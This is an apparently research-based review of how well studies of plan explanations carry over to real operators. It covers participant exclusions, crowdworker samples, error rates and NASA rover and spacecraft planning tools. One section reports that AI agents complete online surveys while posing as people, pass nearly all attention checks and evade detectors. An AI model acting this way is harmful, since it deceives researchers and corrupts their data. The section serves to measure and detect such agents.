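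Suppose each group has 80 careful people, who score 70 points on average, and 20 hurried people, who average 40. Only the careful people open the explanation. The table gives the average scores for a useless explanation and for one that adds 5 points for anyone who opens it.

| | Useless explanation | Explanation worth 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control group, all 100 people | 64 | 64 |
| Explanation group, all 100 people | 64 | 68 |
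| Explanation group, only the 80 who opened it | 70 | 75 |
| Apparent benefit after dropping the other 20 | 6 | 11 |

Excluding participants who rushed makes a useless explanation appear to add 6 points and more than doubles the apparent benefit of a useful one. This happens because the exclusion undoes the random assignment that made the two groups alike at the start.

The simplest remedy is to keep everyone. The comparison then measures the effect of *offering* an explanation, which in the second column is 68 − 64 = 4 points. An employer deciding whether to install the feature may well want this figure, since some operators will ignore it too. Researchers who want the effect of *using* the explanation can estimate it by dividing by the share of people who opened it:

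effect of using = effect of offering / share who opened = 4 / 0.8 = 5 points

This works only if having the explanation available doesn't affect people who never open it, which seems a fairly safe assumption for a button on a screen.

The bias can also make a useless explanation appear harmful. If the 20 people who skip the explanation are the most skilled, and score 90, the control group averages 74, but dropping the skilled people from the explanation group leaves an average of 70. One of Eifler and colleagues' participants used the explanations only as a last resort when "lost". Experienced operators might do the same, so an exclusion rule that inflates the measured benefit among crowdworkers could hide a real benefit among experts.

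Exclusions are less of a problem when the same test applies to both groups. In the robot navigation study, participants in both groups had to calculate the total cost of each proposed route and answer one easy question. Only seven people failed. Even if all seven had been in the explanation group and had answered every question wrong, that group would still have scored about 72%, compared with 56% for the control group.

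### Answers written by language models

Researchers now also have to consider whether a person wrote the answers at all. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that took surveys by itself and reported that it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

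The reply from other survey researchers was that a demonstration is not a measurement of how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour for months. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. (One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.)

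Measured rates of suspected chatbot use so far differ greatly between platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Many of the flagged answers were so poor that the lead author suspects they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Prolific funded the study and built the tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it.

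Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found a much wider gap when they looked for people using chatbots as well as for programs working alone. In the summer of 2025, they ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, accepting only people in the United States with approval rates above 98%. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for repeatedly pasting in outside text or admitting to using AI. The groups had only about 50 people each, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Also, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or even been the same person. Still, sampling error can't explain a difference of that size.

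The robot navigation study dates from 2020, before chatbots of this kind were widely available. A repeat of it on Mechanical Turk today could not rely on the same entry requirements, since Xu and Malkin's participants had met a slightly higher approval threshold. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that people have bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook, so a long record may not belong to the person using the account.

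How much damage this does to a study of explanations depends on what the chatbot does with them. If it answers equally well in both groups, it dilutes the result:

observed difference = (1 − share of automated answers) × difference among real participants

The explanations in the robot study raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points, averaged over good and bad routes. If the explanations had no effect on automated answers, researchers would still observe a gain of about 24 points with 8% of answers automated, but only about 4 points with 84%. The problem is worse if the chatbot uses the explanation, because researchers may then measure a large benefit to software and mistake it for a benefit to people. The robot study gave exact figures for the alternatives, which a language model could easily turn into an answer.

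The cost of automation is also falling. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each. Three of the agents ran entirely on the researchers' own computer, so each survey cost only the electricity. Human participants had received £0.75 for the same survey, and a 20-minute planning study pays several times that. The researchers accept that such agents are still rare on most platforms but doubt that cost will keep them away.

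Agents can be detected, but it takes several methods, because each of the nine agents failed at least one check and no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from humans. But Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software for recognising machine-written text did little better than chance when an agent imitated a particular person throughout a survey. Combining clues from the respondent's behaviour worked better.

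Asking people not to use AI may help a little. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked and 4 of the 50 who were not, though a difference that small could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk partly backfired, since 29.4% of participants then gave useless answers such as "yes" to questions that needed a sentence.

### Where crowdworkers are good evidence

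Crowdworkers are most convincing when an effect depends on abilities that nearly everyone has, such as comparing two pictures or adding up a few numbers. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, for example, a software agent had learnt to make coffee in a simple video game by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object, so the agent failed or wasted effort. Participants watched a video and had to work out what had changed.

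Both groups also saw four snapshots from the video. In the explanation group, each snapshot came with a second image showing what the agent had expected to see at that moment. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The explanation group got 64.9% of answers correct, against 26.5% for the other group, and took no longer. The researchers' overall test does not account for each person giving four answers, but the explanation group also did better in each of the four scenarios taken separately (p < 0.006 every time).

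Spotting a difference between an expected scene and an actual one requires no training, so the direction of this result would probably be the same for engineers. Singh and colleagues were in any case interested in people without a technical background, who might one day have a robot at home. Their participants, aged 19 to 73, were close to these intended users, so the usual objection to crowdworkers mostly doesn't apply.

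The task was less realistic than the sample. To stop participants from relying on common sense, the researchers invented recipes with ingredients such as lava. In a real kitchen, people would know what coffee needs and might find the fault without help, in which case the extra images would add less. The explanation group also reported more trust in the agent, even though everyone had watched it struggle in all four scenarios, so the trust ratings are hard to interpret.

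The robot navigation result has a similar strength, because most people find it hard to judge a route when they can't see the alternatives. Professional experience is unlikely to remove that difficulty altogether, but it could reduce it. Someone who has sent robots through the same building for months may already know the other routes and which corridors cause trouble. A list of alternatives might only be a reminder for them, and could help them much less than it helped crowdworkers seeing the map for the first time.

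## Short sessions, little practice and frequent planner errors

Participants in a typical study use a planner for less than an hour, and the researchers have often planted errors in a large share of its plans. An operator may use the same planner for months and see only a few bad plans. Both differences can change how much an explanation helps.

### A study that invited people back

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) invited crowdworkers to return for a second and third planning problem. In each round of planning, participants chose some properties, and the software computed a plan that had them. Half of the participants could then ask why the plan lacked some other property. The software either listed what they would have to give up to get it or told them they could add it without giving up anything. If no plan could have all the chosen properties,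 this half could ask which ones conflicted.

A conflict, in this study, is a set of properties that no plan can satisfy together, although dropping any one of them solves the problem. For example, a parent might be unable to take a friend to the sports centre, a child to the music school and grandma to the supermarket, while any two of these errands are possible. The three domains differed in what caused the conflicts and in how many there were:

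| Domain, in order of testing | Problem | Source of conflicts | Properties | Conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport | 2 trucks, 5 packages, 9 locations | Fuel | 15 | 37 |
| Parents' Afternoon | Family errands and activities at 6 locations | Opening and pick-up times | 13 | 25 |
| Rovers | 1 Mars rover, 10 tasks, 4 locations | Resources and time limits on sending data | 14 | 102 |

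Eifler and colleagues adjusted the difficulty in small trial runs. Crowdworkers tend to give up quickly when a task is too hard, and they don't need explanations when it is too easy. The range of suitable difficulty is narrow because the number of conflicts grows quickly with the size of the task. The researchers kept each property simple and made most conflicts involve three or more properties, since people easily spot and remember a conflict between two.

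They also tried to avoid "bottlenecks", properties that appear in a large share of the conflicts. This probably removed one of the situations where explanations are most useful, such as when the crater photograph would rule out four other observations. More generally, the tuning selected problems on which half an hour of explanations could make a difference to a newcomer, while an operator's problems are not selected that way.

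Each domain had 100 runs, 50 with explanations and 50 without, and participants had up to 30 minutes to plan. They earned £5 plus up to £2.50 for a high-scoring plan. The researchers tracked the best score each person had reached so far at each moment. The explanation group had the higher average throughout in all three domains, but the strength of the evidence varied. The table gives p-values for the difference in average scores. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

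| | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents' Afternoon | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transport | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers, everyone | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Rovers, returning participants only | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In Parents' Afternoon, explanations helped from the start. In Transport, the groups progressed at a similar pace at first, then the group without explanations slowed down while the other kept finding better trade-offs. In Rovers, the group with explanations progressed faster early on, but the other group caught up. A 10-minute version of the study would have found no benefit in Transport, so even the length of a single session affects the conclusion.

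Everyone did the domains in the same order, so the domains are hard to compare. All the Transport participants were new to the tool, but many of the Parents' Afternoon participants had used it before. The early benefit in Parents' Afternoon may come from the familiar subject matter or from participants already knowing how to use the explanations.

Participants rated the explanations an average of 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every domain, including Rovers, where the measured benefit had almost disappeared by the end. An employer who asked operators after one session whether the explanations helped would therefore learn little about whether the operators' plans had improved.

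### What the returning participants add

Among Rovers participants who had explanations, returning participants scored higher on average than new ones (p = 0.13 after 9 minutes and p = 0.05 after 30). The gap between people with and without explanations was also wider among returning participants than in the whole sample, but it could still easily be due to chance, as the last row of the table shows.

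Eifler and colleagues conclude that experience with the tool matters in this domain, which had the most conflicts. This is plausible because the domain changed each time, so anything people learned was mostly about the tool. If they are right, a single session understates what explanations can do for an operator who uses them every day.

But returning participants chose to come back, and those who enjoyed planning puzzles or were good at them were probably more likely to do so. The study also excluded people who never asked for an explanation, and the dropout rate was 25% among first-time users and zero among returning ones. Everyone who came back with explanations had therefore already shown that they would use them. The returning participants without explanations had not been selected in this way, so part of the wider gap may come from the selection.

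Comparing returning participants' first-session scores with everyone else's could separate practice from selection. If the returning participants already scored higher then, their later success would be weak evidence that practice helped. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

The subgroups were also small, since each was only part of a group of 50, and scores varied a lot from person to person. The subgroups' exact sizes are hard to work out. The paper reports 195 participants, of whom about 75% took part in two domains and 50% in all three. If the 75% includes the people who did all three, that would make about 440 runs, far more than the 300 analysed. The 195 may include people whose runs the researchers later dropped.

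### A language model as the go-between

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up four years later, kept the family scenario but changed how people ask questions. It put a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, between the participant and the planning software. The model translates a typed question such as "Do I have time to buy shoes?" into a formal query, passes it to an algorithm that computes conflicts, and puts the answer into ordinary English, but does no planning itself. It also suggests questions, because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of any.

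The 131 lay participants, recruited through Prolific, each completed one session of 30 to 35 minutes. They watched a 90-second video, practised for up to 10 minutes on a problem with two conflicts, and then had 15 minutes to work on one with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. Of these participants, 66 used the language model, and the other 65 picked questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates. No group worked without explanations, because the 2022 study had already found them useful. The comparison with no explanations therefore comes from an earlier problem with only 25 conflicts.

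The two groups' plans were about equally good. The language model group averaged 20.8 out of 27 points, and 10 people in it found the best solution. The template group averaged 20.5, and 9 people found the best solution. Based on the reported spread of scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1.2 to 1.8 points, so a benefit of about a point is possible but a large one is unlikely.

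The language model group nevertheless rated its interface as significantly more helpful, both for improving plans and for making the task easier. Its members asked half as many questions as the template group (11.4 per person against 22.8), though the software could turn one question into several queries. Those who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suspect that domain experts would ask more complex questions and benefit more, and cite this correlation as support. But it only reflects how many questions lay people asked, so it is weak evidence about the kind of questions experts would ask or what they would gain from them.

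As in 2022, the researchers kept only participants who had used the explanations at least once, but this time they applied the rule to both groups. One interface may still have been easier to ignore than the other.

Some test conditions differed from an operator's work. Participants could see only which goals each plan achieved, while an operator normally has to inspect the plan. Participants also knew the highest possible score, and the software told them when they had reached it. An operator normally has no such signal to stop looking. The researchers did collect their question types from future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company, so people who do real planning work influenced the design, though none took part in the test.

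The language model can also make mistakes. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that it had interpreted 91 correctly. Most failures only led to a request for clarification. The researchers did not measure how often the model's summaries of the conflicts were accurate, and a participant in a 15-minute task is unlikely to notice a wrong one.

### What changes after the first session

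Results from a first session reflect both the explanation and the effort of learning to use it. Participants in the follow-up took about 62% of their questions from the model's suggestions, which is understandable with only 15 minutes on the task. A single session can't show whether operators would, after several weeks, know which questions are worth asking or click the first suggestion out of habit.

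Trust also changes as people find out how the planner's advice turned out. In most plan explanation studies, nothing happens after the participant accepts a plan, or the software shows the right answer at once. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied working gig drivers in four American cities, whose income depended on the outcome. They gave the drivers a tool that estimated earnings for every hour of the week from past data and recommended the most profitable hours within each driver's limits. The drivers used it on seven days within two weeks, could ignore its recommendations, and answered a short survey after each day's work.

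In the researchers' model, initial trust on a scale of 1 to 5 was about 3.7 for drivers who felt that their earnings had matched or beaten the estimate, and about 3.2 for those who felt their earnings had fallen short. Trust also rose over the week, by 0.13 a day on days when earnings seemed to fall short and by 0.01 a day otherwise. By these figures, the gap had closed by the fifth day.

The researchers attribute the slower rise on good days to the higher starting point. Dropouts may also explain part of it, because only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days. If drivers who lost faith in the tool stopped using it, the average trust of those who remained would rise even if nobody changed their mind. A long study needs to count people who leave, and Chen, Sadeh and colleagues treat a missed survey as a sign that a driver had stopped relying on the tool.

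The researchers also expected that showing a range of possible earnings would reduce trust by making the tool's errors more visible, but the ranges increased it. The drivers knew from experience that earnings vary, which might be why the ranges didn't reduce their trust, though the study had no inexperienced group for comparison. The tool was also much simpler than most planners, since it only planned which hours to work.

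Habituation is likely to make explanations less effective. An operator who has opened 500 of them and found every plan acceptable has little reason to read the next one carefully, and may stop opening them. Research on other kinds of automation suggests the same. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role in such lapses, along with the characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation.

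People who rely on a planner may also become worse at planning without it. They would then be less able to judge its explanations, because they use their own planning skill to do so. The available evidence is mostly about a faster process. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes findings that people can be slower or less accurate when they take over from failed automation than when they have done the task by hand throughout. It attributes this to a poor grasp of the current situation, which can develop within one session. Loss of skill would probably take months to appear, so even the seven-day driver study was too short to detect it.

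Practice with the tool should make explanations more useful, but habituation should make them less useful. A result from a first session could therefore overstate or understate the benefit for operators.

### Why researchers plant so many errors

Researchers testing whether an explanation helps people catch bad plans have to include bad plans, and a short session has room for only a few plans in total. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which tested explanations of predictions, participants made eight decisions with each type of explanation, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Some unmanned-vehicle experiments used the same proportion. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was wrong on 6 of 30. In the robot navigation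 study, about half of the proposed routes were not the best.

The planner errors are frequent mainly for statistical reasons. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested a tool that recommends vehicles for missions and was right 75% of the time. The researchers chose this rate so that the tool would be reliable enough for people to use but would also provide "enough data points for statistical power".

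Suppose instead that a study used a more realistic rate of 5 bad plans per 1,000. If 100 participants each judged eight plans, they would see only about four bad ones in total. With three bad plans in every eight, they would see 300. To reach 300 at the lower rate, researchers would need 7,500 participants. They could also run longer sessions, but at two minutes per plan, one person would need nearly seven hours on average to see one bad plan.

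Frequent errors also make participants wary. Experiments with automated aids suggest that one failure influences people more than a run of correct advice. Someone who sees three bad plans in eight soon learns to check everything. An explanation that works well for such a participant may do less for an operator who hasn't seen a bad plan since last month.

### When most rejected plans are good

Even if people judged plans equally well in both situations, the planner's error rate would change how often their rejections are correct. If participants reject 80% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, then among 1,000 plans of which 375 are bad, they reject 300 bad plans and about 62 good ones. Roughly 83% of their rejections are correct.

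Now suppose only 5 of the 1,000 plans are bad. The same people correctly reject 4 and wrongly reject about 100 of the 995 good ones, so only about 4% of their rejections are right. In general:

share of rejections that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of plans that are bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

| | 375 bad plans per 1,000 | 5 bad plans per 1,000 |
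| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad plans rejected | 300 | 4 |
| Bad plans accepted | 75 | 1 |
| Good plans rejected | 62.5 | 99.5 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 83% | 4% |
| Share of all judgements that are right | 86% | 90% |
| Same share if people accept every plan | 62.5% | 99.5% |

The last two rows show why overall accuracy, a common measure in these studies, is a poor guide for operators. Careful checking is far more accurate than accepting every plan at the study's error rate, but less accurate at the lower rate, because needless rejections then greatly outnumber the bad plans. At that lower rate, checking catches 4 bad plans and causes about 100 needless rejections, so it is still worthwhile if a bad plan does more than about 25 times the damage of a needless rejection. That may well be true for a spacecraft, but perhaps not for a delivery schedule.

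The error rate also changes which improvements matter. With 375 bad plans per 1,000, if an explanation raised detection to 100%, users would catch another 75. With 5 per 1,000, they would catch one more, and about 95% of their rejections would still be wrong. For half of the rejections to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%.

Few studies of this size could measure a false alarm rate that low. If 100 participants each judged five good plans, a rate of 0.4% would produce two false alarms in total. The usual design is therefore well suited to testing whether explanations help people catch bad plans, but not to testing whether explanations reduce false alarms to a level an operator could tolerate.

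The same problem arises in other fields that look for rare errors. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns that software for detecting contaminated specimens can score well on standard measures and still produce an unmanageable number of false alerts. It recommends reporting how many alerts staff would have to investigate. Studies of plan explanations could likewise report how many good plans people would reject for each bad one at a realistic error rate.

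### People miss more when targets are rare

The calculation assumed that people would still catch 80% of bad plans when these became rare. Experiments on visual search suggest that they would catch a smaller percentage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first tested this by reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and people then missed 30% of targets instead of 7%.

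Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated people's *sensitivity* (how well they can tell a target from everything else) from their *criterion* (how much evidence they need before they report a target). When targets became rare, the criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change significantly.

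With a shift of this kind, people checking plans would miss more errors but reject fewer good plans. The person in the example catches 80% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Suppose the same person became more reluctant to reject plans and caught only 60% of bad ones, but could still tell bad plans from good equally well. Under the standard model of such decisions, they would wrongly reject about 3% of good plans. With 5 bad plans per 1,000, about 9% of their rejections would be right instead of 4%, but they would accept two of the five bad plans instead of one.

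The size of the average shift is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger effects, perhaps because journals preferred striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. They still expect the shift to go in the same direction in almost any new study of visual search.

Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also missed more targets when targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. This is one of the few cases where evidence from novices seems to apply fairly directly to experts, at least in image searches.

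Why people miss rare targets is less settled. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches by 60 people from the general population when targets appeared on 10% and on 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, a better explanation might not help much, because the person isn't paying attention when it appears. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies in an earlier study improved detection, and that it also increased false alarms. That remedy was to mix in periods with frequent targets and tell people how they did.

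Feedback complicates any comparison with operators, who seldom learn promptly whether a decision was right. The shift towards "absent" was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues also describe the opposite shift in experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rare, people began to include borderline cases in it. Deciding whether a plan is acceptable may have more in common with sorting than with looking for a weapon in a suitcase, so operators who rarely see a bad plan might start rejecting mediocre ones.

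### Rarer errors in planning tasks

A few experiments have varied the error rate of a tool that recommends plans, but none described here used a rate nearly as low as 5 in 1,000. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 novices, mostly students, spent two and a half hours choosing uninhabited vehicles for 120 missions. A "Recommender" proposed one vehicle as Plan A and another as Plan B. Its information was inaccurate on 35% of missions for some participants and on 10% for others, although the proposed vehicle could still be the right one. All participants saw the scores behind the recommendation, and half of each group also saw how the Recommender had calculated them.

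When the advice was good, people given the extra detail correctly accepted it and correctly judged the information behind it 94% of the time, compared with 88% without the detail. They also decided in 13.5 seconds instead of 18. The benefit was greatest with the less reliable Recommender, whose advice people were too ready to reject without the detail.

The extra detail did not help participants reject wrong recommendations from the more reliable Recommender. Those who saw it rejected 65%, compared with 67% among those who did not. With the less reliable Recommender, participants who saw the detail rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants examined the detail less closely when the Recommender was usually right, but they did not track where people looked.

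The drop from 76% to 65% is only suggestive. Across the whole experiment, neither reliability nor its interaction with the extra detail had a significant effect on correct rejections (p = 0.11 and 0.12). The paper reports p = 0.02 for the drop itself, which corresponds to a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The figure for the more reliable Recommender also rests on at most 12 wrong recommendations per person, since rarer errors leave fewer cases to measure.

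Gegoff and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that varied both reliability and transparency. In one, which compared tools that were right 70% and 90% of the time, people accepted more wrong advice from the more reliable tool. More transparency improved their decisions overall, but by about the same amount with either tool. In the other experiment, reliability affected only trust. Even a tool that is right 90% of the time makes errors at 20 times the rate of 5 per 1,000 in the example above, so we can't tell from these experiments whether explanations would help an operator catch a bad plan that turns up once in 200.

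## Studies with spacecraft operators and mission planners

Eifler and colleagues could not recruit NASA employees for their rover problem, but engineers at the space agencies have tried out planning tools on their own colleagues. Most of these studies are small, and few measure whether an explanation led to a better decision. They are mainly useful for showing what professional mission planners want to know about a plan.

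### Who builds a spacecraft plan

Before the Mars 2020 mission, NASA's rover teams mostly built schedules by hand, which took a lot of time. As Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) explain in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, scientists proposed activities, and science planners then fitted them together and checked that the result satisfied every constraint.

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, describe how the work might be divided on a future mission. They work mostly at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and started from the plans for its Europa Clipper spacecraft. Scientists and instrument teams set and rank goals, engineers are responsible for subsystems such as power, and a mission planner oversees the combined plan. The team reviews the plan before sending it to the spacecraft. Other engineers use the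 returned data to work out what the spacecraft did, and they tell the people writing the next plan what condition it is in.

Rover teams must review a lot of data before the day's last chance to send commands. In slides on preparing for the Mars 2020 landing, JPL lists not breaking the spacecraft as the first priority and jokes that even a five-hour planning timeline has "negative margin". A rover in trouble typically stops and waits for help, but a spacecraft flying past a moon can't stop, so a slow response may lose the mission.

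Operators accept plans under a deadline, while working with colleagues who want different things from the spacecraft. Participants in the toy-domain studies mostly judged plans alone, and their choices did not cause any colleague to lose an observation.

### The Mars 2020 scheduler and Crosscheck

The Mars 2020 team uses a ground-based scheduler called Copilot. For each activity, it takes a priority, a predicted duration, the equipment and energy required, the allowed start times and any activities that must come first. It places the activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed.

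Copilot also adds activities that nobody requested, such as heating an instrument or waking the rover's computer. The rover's power source runs constantly, but the computer uses more energy than the source supplies even when it is awake and idle, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. (In the Rovers benchmark, the simplified problem behind the crowdworkers' rover task, *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011) has rovers recharge by staying in the sun.)

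The scheduling method is simple because the team designed it to run on the rover as well, where it has several thousand times less computing power than on a typical laptop. Going back to try other arrangements would take too long there. The ground version works the same way so that the team can learn how the onboard version will behave.

Copilot can therefore fail to place an activity even though some schedule could include it. Unlike a plan-property dependency, such a failure may depend on the order in which Copilot placed the activities. An operator has to understand the scheduler as well as the mission to interpret it.

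Agrawal and colleagues built a tool called Crosscheck to explain these failures. A science planner uses it roughly as follows:

1. **View the schedule at any step.** The screen shows which activities the scheduler had placed by then, which were waiting and which had failed, along with the energy and peak power in use.
2. **Find where the trouble began.** Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with the failed activity and only the top half of the activities ahead of it. If the activity still fails, the cause is in that half. Otherwise, it is in the rest. Repeating this for an activity 64th in line takes about six runs.
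3. **Find the constraints that conflict.** For each constraint, Crosscheck works out the times when the activity could run without violating it. It then looks for the smallest group of constraints that have no such time in common.
4. **Change a constraint and run the scheduler again.** A later activity may now cause a new failure, which the planner can examine in the same way.

In the second step, the failed activity may depend on another activity, such as one that stows the drill. If Crosscheck left that one out, the failed activity would fail again for a reason unrelated to the real schedule. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until it has included every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

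In the third step, two constraints often conflict in an obvious way, for example if an activity must start before noon but also follow a drive that ends at one. Three constraints can conflict even when any two are compatible. Suppose the first allows morning or afternoon, the second morning or evening, and the third afternoon or evening. Each pair has one time in common, but no time satisfies all three. Agrawal and colleagues report that no conflict in realistic plans has involved more than three constraints.

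Sometimes an activity satisfies all of these constraints but would drain the battery too far. Several activities together may be the cause, so Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen moment, with the largest users first. In one example, heating the drive system and the arm accounts for about 92% of the energy listed. A scientist looking for a competing observation to move would see that heating used most of the energy. Heating takes longer when Mars is cold, so moving a drive to a warmer hour might free enough energy.

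Crosscheck lists the conflicting constraints but leaves the planner to choose how to resolve them. In one of the paper's examples, an activity's allowed start times clash with a radio session. The planner can probably widen the start times but is less likely to be able to change how the activity interacts with radio sessions. The planner's knowledge of the mission matters here because the software treats both constraints alike.

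The published evidence that Crosscheck helps comes from weekly test sessions during development, in which science planners built plans and diagnosed failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that the planners could usually tell what to change from the short failure notes alone. Some terms, such as "valid intervals", were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background, and the researchers expected new users to need in-depth training before the landing.

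The participants were the intended users, and they worked on realistic plans over many weeks, so the sessions avoid most of the problems with crowdworker studies. But Agrawal and colleagues do not report the number of participants, a success rate or a comparison with planners who had no notes. They also built the tool they were evaluating. The feedback shows that planners could use the explanations, but not how much time the explanations saved or how many mistakes they prevented.

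The JPL slides report that the team used Copilot in rehearsals and on landing day in February 2021. According to JPL (2025), the onboard planner went into service on 5 October 2023 after two years of testing. It adjusts the schedule when the temperature or battery level differs from the forecast, or when an activity fails or finishes early or late. Activities often finish early, and on the earlier Curiosity rover they took 28% less time than predicted on average. The onboard planner is separate from the AI that chose routes for Perseverance's drives in December 2025, which JPL describes in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

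A rover with an onboard planner may not carry out the schedule that operators approve. The operators are in effect accepting a range of possible schedules, and they may have to work out afterwards why the rover followed a particular one.

### A simulated mission to Neptune

Castano and colleagues studied this situation with an imaginary spacecraft exploring Neptune and its moon Triton. Signals take hours to arrive from there, so the spacecraft would have to respond to events by itself. Operators would send it ranked goals, and an onboard planner would choose the actions.

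The study had six participants. Two of them, an investigation scientist and an autonomy engineer, came from the research team and already knew the scenario. The other four came from JPL flight projects: a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. They played the role of an operations team over three days, first setting goals, then reviewing simulations and sending the plan, and finally examining the data that came back.

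At the start, the participants learned that the spacecraft had found an unexpected plume on Triton. The researchers guided them to plan more images of it, which conflicted with the existing plan. Because the plume might have disappeared by then, the participants told the spacecraft to photograph it only if the onboard software could still detect it. The software detected the plume, and the spacecraft took the images. But the researchers had also written a camera reset into the scenario. The reset used up time, and the spacecraft photographed only the lower-priority feature from the existing plan. The researchers wanted to see whether operators would still trust the spacecraft.

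The tools were click-through prototypes: prepared screens with no working planner behind them. A facilitator operated them on request, which encouraged participants to discuss what they wanted to see and why. Participants also answered survey questions in a daily journal. The researchers transcribed the discussions and grouped related remarks into themes. They had deferred tools that explain and advise during planning to later work, so participants mostly had to find reasons themselves from displays of predicted outcomes.

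The first theme was that some scientists wanted detailed predictions earlier. Participants began with rough estimates and saw results from 10,000 simulated outcomes only after they had debated which observations to give up. The simulations showed a 2% chance of getting all three. One scientist said a team could spend "a month of arguing" before finding this out. The participant list includes only two scientists, one from the research team, so "some scientists" means one or two people. The problem they raised is still real, because the first screens hid an option.

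Participants also alternated between a summary of all outcomes and single plans. They used the summary to find cases close to a power or time limit, then opened a plan to see how that could happen. The Neptune participants had to start from a summary because nobody could read 10,000 outcomes, whereas Chen and colleagues' crowdworkers could read every step of their route. The Neptune study did not compare a selective display with a complete one.

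When the data came back, participants compared them with the predictions. One engineer pointed out that if some data were missing, the closest prediction could suggest what the onboard planner had done. Castano and colleagues were also developing software to estimate what had happened on board from incomplete records. For example, if the spacecraft reports no plume, there may be no plume, or the detector's threshold may be too high, and operators need to know which is more likely.

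Participants used the timeline more than the task network, a diagram of how goals and tasks depend on each other. The autonomy engineer reported doing almost all of the analysis with the timeline, warning messages and resource plot. Castano and colleagues suspect that more complicated plans would make the network more useful. Although the participants were professionals, the small scenario limited what the study could show about the display.

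The last theme was a change in what the team argued about. Operations teams normally decide which observations to include. Here they put in more observations than would fit and debated how to rank them, since nobody knew in advance where the cut-off would fall. The quotation supporting this theme also came from the autonomy engineer, so an independent participant might have described the change differently.

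A ranking could still cause conflict. Adding one observation reduced the chance of another taking place from nearly 100% to 70%, and the scientist who had asked for the second felt it had been compromised, even though it would probably still happen. Some scientists also found it somewhat arbitrary to set priorities using models of poorly understood places. The mission planner replied, "Such is planning". Participants brought professional habits to these arguments, but they were playing roles and had no real observations to lose.

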